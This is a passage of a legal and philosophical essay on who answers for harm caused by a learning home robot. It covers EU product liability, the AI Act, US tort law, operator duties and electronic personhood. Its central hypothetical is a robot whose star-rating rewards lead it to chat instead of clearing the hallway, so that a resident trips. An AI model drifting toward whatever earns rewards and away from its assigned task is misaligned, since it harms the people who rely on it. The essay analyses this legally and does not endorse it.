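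The resident still faces a difficulty that has little to do with learning. Her robot failed to pick up a bag rather than knocking her over, and homes without robots have bags on the floor too. Recital 30 ties defectiveness to a lack of safety, not to a lack of fitness for use, so the manufacturer could argue that its robot became useless but not dangerous. Bertolini's own standard, that a robot should be as safe as the non-robotic technology it replaces, might even help the manufacturer, since a resident with only a broom would also have to pick up the bag herself.

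Much would depend on how the company sold the robot. Courts must take account of a product's presentation, the needs of its intended users and, where its "very purpose is to prevent damage", as with the recitals' example of a smoke alarm, any failure to fulfil that purpose. The resident has a good argument that she was entitled to rely on the robot if the advertisements promised older people a floor free of things to trip over, but a weaker one if they promised only a tidier home. She could reply that a robot which cleared the hallway every day for weeks and then gradually stopped is worse than no robot, because the household had lost the habit of looking down. That seems psychologically right, but a court might not accept it. Her case would be much easier if she had tripped over the robot itself, parked in the doorway.

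### Whether learned behaviour is still under the manufacturer's control

If a court accepts that the robot was unsafe, the manufacturer's most natural defence is Article 11(1)(c), which exempts a company that proves the defect probably did not exist when it placed the product on the market. The robot tidied well when it left the factory, and it changed later, in a customer's home.

For digital products, the European Union has largely removed this defence. Under Article 11(2), a manufacturer cannot use it if the defect is due to software (including updates), a lack of updates necessary for safety, or a substantial modification, provided that the cause is within the manufacturer's control. Under Article 4(5), control includes components and modifications that the manufacturer supplies, makes, authorises or consents to, and the ability to supply software updates, directly or through another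 company. Article 7(2)(e) also requires a court assessing the robot's safety to consider the moment it left the manufacturer's control, and a robot has not yet left that control if the company can still send it updates in the thirtieth week.

The Directive does not define "software", so it is unclear whether the word covers learned behaviour. The manufacturer wrote the learning procedure, but the weights in the thirtieth week also reflect months of ratings from the household. The manufacturer could argue that these weights are closer to the household's data than to anything it supplied, and recital 13 excludes information from the definition of a product.

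One good reply is that the European Union, in recital 50, lists "machine-learning algorithms" among the things for which manufacturers remain liable after sale, if the software is within their control. A more important reply is that Article 11(2) requires only that the defect be *due to* software, so the learned behaviour need not itself be software. The robot drifted because the manufacturer's learning procedure let ratings for conversation outweigh the hallway task. This second reply also works if the change is in the robot's memory. A note that the resident likes to talk after lunch may be only information, but software gives that note priority over the bag.

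Izquierdo Grau also regards control as decisive, because a manufacturer that keeps control can correct what the product has learned. The case is harder when a robot learns offline and nobody can update it. The manufacturer could say that its control ended at delivery and cite recital 18, under which merely making it technically possible to add a component does not amount to consent. The household would answer that a panel which asks for ratings does more than make them possible. It could also argue that the defect was present from the start, since the robot already had the faulty learning procedure at delivery, even though the effects appeared only after time with a friendly resident. If a court accepts this second argument, the later-defect defence fails whether or not the company kept control.

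### Defects that nobody could have discovered

Article 11(2) removes only the defence that the defect arose later. A manufacturer can still avoid liability under Article 11(1)(e) by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Lawyers call this the development risk defence, and it is the provision in the Directive closest to Matthias's claim that nobody could have known.

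The test is demanding because Recital 52 refers to the most advanced objective knowledge accessible while the product was within the manufacturer's control, not to what the company actually knew. For a robot that receives updates, this period includes the weeks of drift, so the manufacturer would have to explain why nobody could have found the problem even as the ratings and the hours beside the chair accumulated. The test also concerns whether anyone could discover the defect, not whether anyone could predict what one robot would do on a particular day. Bertolini drew the same distinction under the 1985 rules, limiting unforeseeable risks to extremely remote uses and to risks that existing knowledge does not even allow people to perceive as risks.

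Star ratings are unlikely to meet that standard, because Wiener warned about badly chosen purposes in 1960. The defence could matter more for a robot that generates its own goals, if researchers had no reliable way to test what it might come to pursue. Using the defence this way would be in some tension with recital 32, which would keep manufacturers liable for unexpected behaviour. A court could reconcile the two by holding that behaviour can be unexpected even when the weakness that allows it is easy to find.

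The same fall could lead to compensation in one country but not in another, because Article 18 lets member states keep existing rules that deny manufacturers this defence. They may also introduce new rules of this kind for specific categories of product, if these are proportionate and serve the public interest.

### Proving what happened inside the robot

The resident has none of the records that would show how the robot changed. Under Article 9, once she has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it holds. Under recital 42, this includes documents the manufacturer has to create by compiling what it has, and a court can require it to present them in an understandable form. For the tidying robot, that might mean a weekly chart of ratings and hours spent tidying. The court must protect trade secrets,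 but the manufacturer cannot refuse just because the information is confidential.

If the manufacturer does not disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the robot was defective. It also presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage, or if the robot did not meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury. Failing to keep legally required logs counts as a breach of such a rule. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect.

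The most useful rule for learning robots is probably Article 10(4). If a claimant still faces excessive difficulty proving her case after disclosure, particularly because the technology is complex, she needs to show only that a defect, or its causal link to her injury, is likely. The court must then presume it. According to recital 48, she does not have to explain how the AI system works or why its characteristics make her case hard to prove. So she could show that the robot used to clear the hallway, that it stopped as its ratings for conversation rose, and that she fell over something it would once have picked up, without having to trace her fall to particular model weights.

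The manufacturer can rebut each of these presumptions. It might show from its own records that the robot was charging when someone dropped the bag, and would not have reached the bag in time even in its first week.

### When learning produces a new product

A robot that changes enough may legally become a different product. Under Article 4(18), a modification is substantial if it meets the threshold set by product safety law. Where that law sets no threshold, a change is substantial if it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment, and if it also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk. In recital 40, the lawmakers say that an AI system's continuous learning can cause such a modification.

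The move from tidying to keeping company looks like a change of purpose, or at least of performance. The question of the bag comes up again when we ask whether the move also increases the risk. If a robot that sits beside a chair is no more dangerous than one that tidies, the change is not substantial under this definition, even if the household notices a big difference.

The part about foresight gives a manufacturer little help whether or not it anticipated the change. If its risk assessment included drift towards conversation, it can deny that a substantial modification took place, but it then has trouble arguing that nobody could have discovered the problem. If it never considered the possibility, the change may count as substantial, but Article 11(2) stops the company from relying on the fact that the defect arose later if the change was within its control.

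The resident would not become the manufacturer of the new product by teaching it. Under Article 8(2), a person who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control takes over the manufacturer's liability only if she then makes it available on the market or puts it into service. Both terms refer to commercial activity, and a resident who gives her robot star ratings at home is not running a business. A leasing company that retrains robots and sends them to new customers might meet the condition, but that possibility belongs with the argument for holding operators responsible.

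The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product reached the market, or after 25 years for some injuries that are slow to appear. A substantial modification also starts a new ten-year period, which under recital 40 begins when the modification "is actually made". That date is easy to identify when a company installs an update, but very hard when a robot's behaviour drifts over thirty weeks. Izquierdo Grau criticises the ten-year period as unsuitable for products whose features change over time. With the tidying robot, for example, a court might have to choose between the first week in which it spent more time talking than tidying and the first in which it left the hallway uncleared, even though no particular event marked the change in either week.

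### The untidy flat

In the second ending, the household has no claim under the Directive. Article 6 limits compensation to death and personal injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data not used professionally. Personal injury includes medically recognised damage to psychological health, but not annoyance at a messy living room. Damage to the defective product itself does not count either, and recital 24 excludes pure economic loss, such as paying for a service one does not receive.

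The household also loses its right to see evidence, because Article 9 applies only in proceedings for damage caused by a defective product. An injured resident therefore has a good chance of learning what changed her robot, but the law doesn't help an uninjured resident find out.

The buyer can still turn to contract law, which the Directive leaves untouched. Under Directive (EU) 2019/771 on consumer sales, a buyer whose goods do not conform to the contract can demand that the seller repair or replace them and, if that fails, can seek a lower price or end the contract. A robot sold to tidy that no longer tidies seems an obvious candidate. The seller is liable for faults that existed at delivery and appear within two years, so a buyer would again argue that the learning procedure was faulty from the beginning. If the contract also provides for digital services to be supplied continuously,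 the seller is liable for faults that arise in those services during that time.

But that directive covers contracts that transfer ownership, and this household leases its robot. The household would have to rely mainly on the lease and on national law about hired goods. Its claim would be against the leasing company, which could then try to recover its losses from the manufacturer. The household can probably demand a robot that tidies if the lease promises one, but if the lease promises a robot that "adapts to your needs", the company may reply that it supplied one.

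### What counts as the design in American law

American product liability is mostly state law, and it usually divides defects into three kinds. In Bertolini's summary, a product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and a warning defect if the manufacturer failed to warn of the risk. When a robot learns, it is unclear what counts as its design.

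The most sensible thing to count as the robot's design is the learning procedure together with its limits, since the manufacturer wrote these and they are the same in every robot it sold. The resident would then propose an alternative design in which ratings could change the robot's conversation and its route through the flat but not whether it cleared the hallway. If the design were instead whatever the robot does now, every household would have a robot of a different design, and nobody at the company would have designed any of them. Counting only the policy the robot had at the factory would let the manufacturer say that it sold a good tidier and that everything since then is an alteration.

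Courts often compare costs and benefits in such cases, using a formula named after the judge Learned Hand. A precaution is reasonable if its burden *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* multiplied by the size of the loss *L*. Suppose drift of this kind causes one serious fall for every 5,000 robots, and a fall costs $50,000. Then *P* × *L* is $10 per robot, and a manufacturer that could have protected the hallway for $3 per robot should have done so. *B* also includes whatever users lose when the robot learns less freely, which is probably very little for a hallway rule.

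The manufacturer may also argue that the household altered the product. Section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential statement of the law, makes a seller liable only if the product reaches the user without substantial change. State courts have disagreed about later alterations. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), New York's highest court refused to hold a manufacturer liable for the design of a moulding machine after an employer had cut a hole in its safety gate. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), which involved a meat grinder whose guard someone had removed, the same court held that a manufacturer may still have to warn users about foreseeable alterations. Other states also allow design claims when the alteration was foreseeable.

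These cases are a poor model for the tidying robot. The employer in *Robinson* defeated a safety feature, while the resident used the panel on the robot's chest as the manufacturer asked her to. Manufacturers can easily foresee changes that they invite users to make.

The AI LEAD Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025 by Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, would address some of this uncertainty. It would classify AI systems as products and let people bring federal claims against their developers on grounds including defective design and failure to warn. The bill is only a proposal, so for now the resident would have to rely on her state's law. Because a physical machine caused her fall, she would at least avoid the argument over whether software on its own is a product.

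### Unfairness and the fear of frozen robots

Manufacturers may reasonably object that this view makes them liable for what other people teach their robots. The company never met the resident, and most of its customers would not want it watching their living rooms. Manufacturers can argue that they should not be liable when an owner rewards a robot for the wrong behavior, just as a carmaker is not liable when an owner drives badly.

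Part of the reply is Marino and Tamburrini's principle that whoever takes the benefits also takes the burdens. Bertolini adds that employers pay for harm their employees do in the course of their work, even if the employers selected and supervised them carefully. The comparison with the bad driver is also misleading. A driver knows that steering moves the car, but the resident could not tell from the panel that giving five stars for a pleasant chat would leave her hallway uncleared. Article 13 of the Directive allows a court to reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was at fault, but it is hard to see an honest rating as a fault.

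The complaint is stronger when the manufacturer could not have limited the learning at a reasonable cost. The manufacturer would then pay mainly because it can afford to, which may be good policy but is a weak moral argument. The development risk defence protects manufacturers in some of these cases, but only in countries that allow it.

Another worry is that liability will make robots worse. The cheapest way for a manufacturer to avoid paying for learned behaviour is to stop the robot from learning once it leaves the factory, and such a robot may never find out where a household keeps its cups. Wagner would answer that manufacturers should face both the costs and the benefits of their designs. If people value a robot that learns, they will pay more for it, and the extra revenue can cover the cost of an occasional fall. Manufacturers are also liable only for defects that cause certain kinds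 of damage, so they can let a robot learn about cups, routes and bedtimes at very little legal risk.

Bertolini accepts that the makers of some useful machines need gentler treatment. His example is the robotic prosthesis, which has countless uses and few potential buyers, so strict liability could be too heavy a burden for its makers. He thinks the law can treat an autonomous vacuum cleaner like any other household device. A tidying robot is much more like the vacuum cleaner than the prosthesis.

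The more serious danger is that the European rules encourage manufacturers to sell learning robots they cannot update. Control depends partly on the ability to send updates, so a manufacturer might give up that ability in the hope of recovering the defence that the defect arose after sale. Recital 51 states that the Directive does not itself oblige anyone to provide updates. The household would be worse off, because such a robot would be harder to correct once its goals began to drift. Courts could discourage such designs by treating a learning procedure without adequate limits as a defect from the day of sale. A manufacturer that keeps control is tempted instead to record everything in the flat, in case it ever needs to prove what the robot learned and from whom.

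## The view that those who deploy and teach the robot answer

A complete record of what the robot learned, and from whom, might help the manufacturer's case. Suppose the manufacturer sold a thousand identical robots and only this one spends its days beside a chair. All thousand have the same learning procedure, so the procedure alone cannot explain why only this one changed. This robot differs from the others in where the leasing company put it and what the people there rewarded, so on this view the company and those people should be responsible for the change.

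The leasing company, as the robot's operator, is easier to hold responsible. It placed a learning robot with someone who is home all day, it collects a monthly fee, and it could have sent someone to check the hallway. Marino and Tamburrini apply their principle about benefits and burdens to producers, but it seems to fit a company that earns its money from the robot's daily work just as well. The household also benefits, and one of its members supplied the experience that shaped the robot. If she had trained a human helper to put conversation before the hallway, few people would blame the school the helper once attended.

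The comparison with the other robots proves less than it seems to. A resident's responsibility can hardly depend on how strangers rate their robots, yet if all thousand robots had drifted, the same reasoning would point to the manufacturer, even if this household had behaved in exactly the same way.

### Taught skills and self-learned skills

The European Parliament (2017) adopted a version of this view in a resolution on robotics, which passed by 451 votes to 138 (*Civil law rules on robotics*). The resolution asked the European Commission to propose legislation but was not binding.

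In paragraph 56, Parliament proposed that liability should be proportional to the instructions a robot actually received and to its autonomy, so that the more a robot can learn, and the longer its training, the greater its trainer's responsibility. Parliament also warned against confusing skills from training with skills that depend strictly on the robot's ability to teach itself. It added that, at least for now, a human must be responsible and not the robot.

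The rule about length makes sense for a technician who spends months teaching a factory robot to weld. She decides what to teach, checks the result and can start again, so every extra month gives her more influence and more chances to notice a mistake. The resident gave star ratings for thirty weeks without knowing that she was teaching anything, and she knew no more at the end than at the start. The length of training would still make her more responsible every week, while a measure based on instructions would give her almost no responsibility, because she never gave any instructions. Paragraph 56 includes both measures but doesn't provide a way to choose between them.

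Taught skills are easy to tell from self-learned ones at the extremes. If the resident guides the robot's arm to show it where the mugs go, she has taught it something. If the robot finds a faster way round the sofa while nobody is watching, it has taught itself. Star ratings mix the two. The robot's software produced different behaviours, including staying in the room and talking, and the resident's stars determined which of them it repeated more often. Each five-star rating was both a lesson, because the robot changed in response to it, and a reward, because the learning procedure was designed to collect more of them. Even with the full log, an investigator could not sort these ratings into Parliament's two categories.

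It would be more useful to ask what the trainer could reasonably have known about the effects of her signals. A resident who asks the robot to sit with her knows what she is asking for, but she doesn't know what a five-star rating will change unless somebody has told her. If the panel had displayed a message such as "More talking means less tidying. Is that what you want?" before each update, her answer would have been a decision about that trade-off. But the manufacturer designed the panel, so how much responsibility the resident bears depends largely on the manufacturer.

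Parliament did not settle who is responsible for the skills a robot teaches itself. However, in a model licence annexed to the resolution, it recognised users' right to expect a robot to do every job its makers expressly designed it to do. A household with an untidy flat could invoke that right against the leasing company, which would reply that the household's own ratings had caused the robot to stop tidying.

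### The operator on site and the operator at a distance

Two years later, the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, a group of independent experts convened by the Commission, made more detailed proposals in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019). The group found the traditional categories of owner, user and keeper unhelpful and preferred "operator", meaning the person who controls the risk of operating the technology and benefits from its operation. Under that definition, both the leasing company and the household could be operators.

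The experts therefore distinguished two kinds of operator. The frontend operator primarily decides how the technology is used and benefits from that use. The backend operator continuously defines the technology's features and provides essential support from a distance. In their example, the owner of a self-driving car decides when and where to drive, while a company keeps updating the maps and software and decides what maintenance the car needs. Where the law imposes strict liability, the experts would place it on whichever operator has more control over the risks. They expected this to be the frontend operator very often, but thought responsibility should shift to the backend operator as it takes on more of the continuous control.

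In the flat, the household is the best candidate for frontend operator. The backend operator is whoever stores the ratings and sends the updates, which may be the manufacturer or a leasing company that runs the service. The resident chose the star ratings, but the backend operator could see their effect on the robot and could change it. The backend operator therefore had more control over the risk, and bears more of the responsibility if control is what counts.

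The group would probably not have imposed strict liability here, however. It reserved this mainly for technology that moves in public spaces and can typically cause significant harm, such as vehicles and drones, and thought that smart home appliances would usually not qualify. It did mention cleaning robots above a certain weight and speed, at least where they expose other people to risk. A humanoid might be heavy enough, but its weight played no part in the accident, because the resident tripped over a bag. Strict liability would not help the household with the untidy flat either way, because it typically excludes purely financial losses.

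For less dangerous technology, the experts proposed duties of care. An operator should choose a system that suits the task and its own skills, monitor it and maintain it, and should pay if it carelessly fails to. In their example, an airline buys a plane whose new autopilot software may, in very rare circumstances, cause a crash unless the pilot disables it. The airline has to learn about the feature, monitor the plane and train its pilots, while the manufacturer has to warn the airline and possibly offer courses. A leasing company that did not check on a learning robot for thirty weeks looks like a careless airline. The household is more like the passengers, except that it has also been changing how the robot behaves without knowing it.

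### When a purpose changes and nobody changes it

The European Union's AI Act places most of its duties for "high-risk" AI systems on the provider, roughly the company that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name. Others can take over those duties. Under the current text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, any distributor, importer, deployer (a person or organisation that uses the system professionally) or other third party becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of another system so that that system becomes high-risk.

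Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, gives an example of a changed purpose. A company licenses a general-purpose chat system and uses it to build a tool that ranks job applicants. Recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system and must have it assessed. The original provider no longer counts as the provider of this system but must cooperate. Since the amendments of 2026, this can include handing over technical documentation, disclosing known failure modes and giving access for testing. The original provider does not have these duties if it clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one.

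Companionship is not on the list of high-risk uses, so Article 25 would probably not apply to the tidying robot even if the leasing company openly relabelled it as a companion. But emotion recognition is on the list, and a robot that earns stars for good conversation might learn to read boredom in the resident's face. If it did so without anyone deciding that it should, it is unclear whether anyone would have changed its intended purpose.

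Under the wording of the Act, thirty weeks of ratings probably do not change the tidying robot's intended purpose. Article 25 applies to parties who "modify the intended purpose". The Act's definition, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain*, describes this as the use the provider intends, as specified in the information it supplies, such as the instructions for use. The ratings do not alter that information. Schnurr considers a similar case, in which an AI assistant with planning abilities and access to a company's systems starts contributing to high-risk activities that nobody assigned to it. He concludes that this part of Article 25 is "not well-suited" to purposes that emerge from a system's own behaviour. His paper received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which have an interest in how far providers' duties extend,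 but the text of the Act supports him on this point.

Who is responsible could change once somebody notices the robot's new goal. If the leasing company sees from its data that the robot now reads faces, and starts advertising it as a companion that understands moods, the company has adopted the new purpose and can no longer say that nobody decided on it. Responsibility is harder to judge if the company notices and keeps quiet.

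The rule on substantial modification exempts changes to a high-risk system that continues to learn after sale, if the provider determined those changes in advance and documented them in its initial assessment. Schnurr points out that providers can choose how broadly to define that assessment, which affects who has to pay for a new one later. He leaves open what happens when a personnel department uses the vendor's menu to adjust a hiring system's scoring weights, which may change the risks without changing the code or the training data. The panel on the robot's chest is a menu of this kind, but the people using it do not know that they are configuring anything.

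Article 25 will matter only gradually, because the duties for listed high-risk uses apply from 2 December 2027 and those for AI in products under EU safety law from 2 August 2028. Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* gave these dates when they were still a proposal, and the EU has since adopted them. Whoever takes on a provider's duties must answer to regulators, but that does not by itself compensate someone whose wrist was broken.

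### The withdrawn directive and the claims that remain

In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made such claims easier to prove while still requiring fault. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* describes its two main tools: courts could have presumed a causal link unless the defendant showed otherwise, and they could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems suspected of causing damage. The resident might have used the presumption against a careless leasing company, but her robot would probably not have been high-risk, as disclosure required.

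The Commission has withdrawn the proposal. It announced in February 2025 that it expected to do so, citing "no foreseeable agreement" among member states. The announcement came after the American vice-president, JD Vance, criticised European regulation of AI at a summit in Paris, but Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the proposal's prospects already looked unpromising. The formal notice of withdrawal appeared on 6 October 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

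Under national law, the resident can still argue that the leasing company was negligent because it sent out a robot that learns and never checked what it had learned. In most countries she would have to prove what a careful company would have done, that this company did less, and that she fell as a result. But the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies found that courts in Estonia and Hungary presume fault, and that judges in many countries have raised the standard of care so far that fault-based liability is hard to tell apart from strict liability.

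A claim against the resident would be much weaker. Suppose her visiting grandchild trips over the bag instead, and an insurer tries to recover the hospital bill from the resident. A court would ask what a reasonable person would have foreseen when tapping five stars, which is very little. The insurer would do better to argue that she saw the bag in the hallway and left it there, but that would be a claim of ordinary carelessness, with almost no connection to training a robot.

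### Keepers, employers and parents

The law has long held some people liable for behaviour they did not choose in detail. Marino and Tamburrini give parents, factory owners and pet owners as examples. They think it is telling that children and pets come to mind, because both show the flexible, intelligent behaviour that distinguishes learning robots from other machines.

The keeper of an animal is an attractive model because a household shapes its dog much as the resident shaped the robot. A dog that gets scraps at the table learns to beg, whatever its owners intended. European legal systems often make the keeper pay for the damage an animal does, sometimes regardless of fault and sometimes by presuming fault, and the victim does not have to explain why the animal acted as it did. But the robot's manufacturer can change its behaviour overnight from another country, which a breeder cannot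 do with a dog. People also know roughly how dogs respond to being fed at the table, but nobody has lived with learning robots long enough to predict them in the same way. These rules also deal with damage that an animal causes, such as a bite, and not with its failure to do a task, such as picking up a bag.

Employment is a better model for the resident's fall because an employer can be liable for tasks left undone. The Expert Group proposed that anyone who uses an autonomous machine in place of a human helper should be as liable for the machine as they would be for the helper. In its example, a surgical robot injures a patient through an unforeseeable malfunction, and the hospital has to pay even though it took every precaution. National rules differ a good deal. A German employer can escape liability by showing that it chose and supervised the helper carefully. A leasing company that never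 looked at its robot would find that hard to show. In Austria, an employer is generally liable to outsiders only if the helper was unfit for the job or the employer knew that the helper was dangerous.

Many of these rules require the helper to have done something wrong, and it is not obvious what that means for a machine. The experts reached no final conclusion, but they leaned towards judging machines by the standard for a human helper until machines become better than humans at preventing harm, and after that by the standard of comparable machines. The human standard is easy enough to apply to the tidying robot, since a cleaner who chatted all afternoon and left a bag in the hallway would have been careless.

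The analogy is weaker when the robot is no longer doing the job it was deployed to do. In an English case of 1834, *Joel v Morison*, the judge explained that a master is not liable when his servant is "going on a frolic of his own". A leasing company might make the same argument about what its tidying robot did beside the chair. The defence works for human employers because workers have private lives and purposes that the employer does not control. It is weak when the robot's goal changed because the company's own equipment prompted people for ratings, and it could succeed only if the new goal were in some sense the robot's own. A robot may also be harder to correct. A cleaner told once to do the hallway first will understand what went wrong, but a robot that learned the opposite from hundreds of ratings may need hundreds more.

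Parents seem closest to trainers, since they too teach by approving and disapproving, often without meaning to. German law lets them escape liability if they supervised the child properly, whereas French courts have held parents liable without fault since 1997. But parents' responsibility shrinks as the child learns, from most of the responsibility when a four-year-old throws a stone to none when a nineteen-year-old does. Under Parliament's formula, the trainer's responsibility instead grows with the robot's ability to learn and the length of its training. That may be right for a machine that never becomes responsible for itself, but then the comparison with parents no longer supports it. Robots also differ from children in that a company designs how they learn, and a leasing company can reset them.

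### How much a household can know

One objection is that a household cannot understand what it is teaching. The resident cannot read the robot's weights or see how much a single star changes, she does not know that her grandson's taps count as much as her own, and somebody else holds the records. It seems unfair to make her answer for a process that the robot's own engineers might struggle to follow. It would also be self-defeating, because sensible adults would stop giving ratings if they could be held liable for them, and the robot would then learn mainly from children like the grandson.

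The objection is right that the household may not know why the robot's behaviour changed or how to reverse it, but the household can see the change and telephone the leasing company. By the thirtieth week, anyone who walks through the flat can see that the robot is beside the chair and the bag is on the floor. If the relatives notice this, learn that the robot can be reset and decide to leave it as it is, they have a much weaker complaint about the mess. The slow pace of the drift is some excuse for noticing late, and so is the resident's enjoyment, since people rarely report a fault they like.

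Defenders of this view can therefore assign duties according to each party's skill and control. The household would have to follow clear warnings, report obvious changes and refrain from deliberately teaching the robot something dangerous. The leasing company, which rents out many robots and can hire specialists, would have to watch for drift and correct it. The Expert Group was somewhat harsher on operators. It held that they should still bear the risk of lacking the necessary skills, but that producers must design, describe and market their products so that operators can meet their duties. This seems fair for an airline, but for a resident, whom the group's broad definition might also make an operator, it seems fair only if she could actually follow the instructions.

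The Expert Group advised against keeping logs in an AI-equipped doll, partly because they would include recordings of a child's conversations, and the same concern applies to a robot that talks with a lonely person. But the leasing company could have caught this drift without watching her, by tracking the hours its robot spent tidying each week. If the manufacturer had not built the robot to record those hours, and the leasing company had to pay because the records were missing, the group's proposals would let the company recover the money from the manufacturer. The proposals would also make companies that jointly supply one product liable together when the victim can show that some part of it caused her injury in a way that makes someone liable, but cannot show which part.

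Grading the duties this way places most of the responsibility on the leasing company and very little on the person who taught the robot. It also leaves some injuries uncompensated. The resident may have given honest ratings, the manufacturer may have explained the panel clearly, and the leasing company may have checked the hours every week and found them only slightly low. If the resident then trips over the one bag the robot missed, everyone has met their duty of care, and she recovers nothing from a claim based on fault.

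## The view that the robot itself, or a common fund, should answer

This resident could be compensated in two ways even though nobody was careless. A court could treat the robot as a party that owes her money, or an insurer or a common fund could pay her without anyone looking for fault. People often discuss these ideas together, partly because the European Parliament listed both in paragraph 59 of its 2017 resolution, among options for the European Commission to study. But neither depends on the other. A fund can pay for a broken wrist whatever the robot's legal status, and legal status doesn't enable a robot to pay unless it also has money.

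### Electronic persons

The last option on Parliament's list was to create, "in the long run", a special legal status for at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots. They would become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Parliament reasoned that the more autonomous a robot is, the less it resembles a simple tool in the hands of its manufacturer, owner or user. It also expected robots that learn from their own experience to behave in ways nobody could foresee.

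A legal person is anything that can have rights and duties under the law. Companies and the Whanganui River in New Zealand are legal persons, so the status does not imply a mind. Lawmakers can also give a legal person some rights and duties without others. An electronic person might have only a duty to pay compensation and a right to hold money for that purpose.

In 2018 Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois, wrote an open letter urging the Commission to reject the idea. More than 150 experts had signed it by April, according to Euronews (2018), and 257 by 8 June, according to RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018). The signatories called the new status "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic". They thought Parliament had only "a superficial understanding" of how robots learn, as quoted in The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on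 science fiction*. They denied that self-learning robots make it impossible to hold people liable.

They also argued that no existing kind of legal person suits a robot. TechSPARK's *Bristol AI experts say rights for robots could be dangerous for humanity* (2018) explains that they feared treating robots like humans would give them human rights, while treating them like companies would wrongly suggest that a human represents and directs each one. The worry about human rights has little force against a status limited to paying compensation. The point about companies is stronger, because a company has directors who can answer a letter, hire a lawyer and change what the company does. The only people who could do this for the tidying robot work for the leasing company or the manufacturer, and the household could sue those companies directly.

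It is also unclear which robots would qualify. Parliament defined autonomy as the ability to take decisions and carry them out independently of external control or influence. One signatory replies in the RENFORCE Blog post that even the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation in which cells live or die by a few fixed rules, could be said to take decisions, and that every robot has a builder who influences it. Learning makes the problem worse because the tidying robot might fail a test of autonomy at delivery and pass it in the thirtieth week without anyone registering it again.

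The Commission never proposed such a status, and some American states have ruled it out. Idaho was the first to pass a law denying personhood to artificial intelligence, along with animals, inanimate objects and elements of the environment, and Utah passed a similar law in 2024.

### Robots and companies

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher List (2021) takes the comparison with companies more seriously. He argues that a well-organised company is an agent in its own right, because economists cannot explain what it does without ascribing goals to it. In his view, a company can also do wrong when no individual did enough wrong to account for the harm. His example is a ferry disaster that resulted from sloppiness throughout the company. No court held anyone responsible to a degree that seemed adequate, and List thinks that holding the company itself responsible could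 have closed this gap. He suggests that some AI systems might one day bear responsibility in the same way.

List does not think we may hold something responsible just because nobody else is available. A hurricane, for example, is not responsible for the damage it does, even when no human is to blame. He thinks an agent can be responsible only if it can judge what is right and wrong and act on that judgement, has the information it needs to do so, and controls what it does. The tidying robot may well control whether it picks up the bag, and its cameras may have registered the bag, but it does not judge that leaving a bag in a hallway is wrong. List sets robotic floor cleaners aside as too limited to raise new problems, and he thinks such weaker systems may be best understood as advanced tools. A humanoid that talks and plans is more capable than a floor cleaner, but it is probably no more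 able to judge right and wrong.

Electronic personhood could also protect the people behind the robot from liability. The International Tin Council, which a group of states set up to intervene in the tin market, became insolvent when the price of tin collapsed. Its creditors tried to recover their money from the member states, but the House of Lords held that the creditors' contracts were with the Council. A manufacturer could similarly give each robot legal personality and only €5,000. A resident whose injury cost €20,000 would then win her case but recover at most €5,000. Courts can sometimes hold the people who control a company liable for its debts, but they rarely do, and they might find that nobody had told the robot to spend its afternoons beside the chair.

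List replies that personhood need not excuse anyone. Directors can still be responsible for what their company does, and people can likewise be responsible for an AI system if they knowingly operated it, authorised its use or designed it. He adds that unpredictability alone does not excuse a manufacturer. This is a fair answer, but it leaves little reason for electronic personhood. If the manufacturer and the leasing company are liable anyway, the resident gains nothing from being able to sue the robot as well. If neither is liable, the robot can pay her only with money that somebody has set aside for it, which is in effect insurance.

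List wants insurance or other financial guarantees. He proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system meets his three conditions or legal representatives take over its responsibility. Failing that, its owners or operators should be strictly liable. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that requiring "moral" AI is too onerous, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check an AI system's quality. It also objects that an agreement to transfer responsibility works only if there is an independent reason to hold whoever accepts it responsible. A leasing company that agrees to take responsibility for the robot must have some further connection to what went wrong before it can be held responsible, much like the director with a blank cheque in the debate about weapons.

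### What a robot would need to deserve blame

A robot could pay compensation without deserving blame, as an insurer does. To deserve blame, it would have to be an agent whose conduct is in some sense its own. Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, distinguish what engineers and philosophers mean by autonomy. Engineers call a robot autonomous if it can perceive, learn and act without an operator. Moral responsibility usually requires more, including something like the capacity to choose one's own goals. They imagine a soldier's son who becomes a mercenary, grows uneasy after a couple of years of bloodshed, gives up nearly everything he believed in and becomes a peace activist. They ask whether anybody can imagine a robot doing the same.

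Hakli and Mäkelä argue that a robot would not be responsible even if engineers eventually built every capacity it now lacks, including consciousness and the ability to reflect on its values, because of how it acquired those capacities. Most other sceptics base their case on a particular missing capacity, such as the ability to suffer, and engineers then promise to build it.

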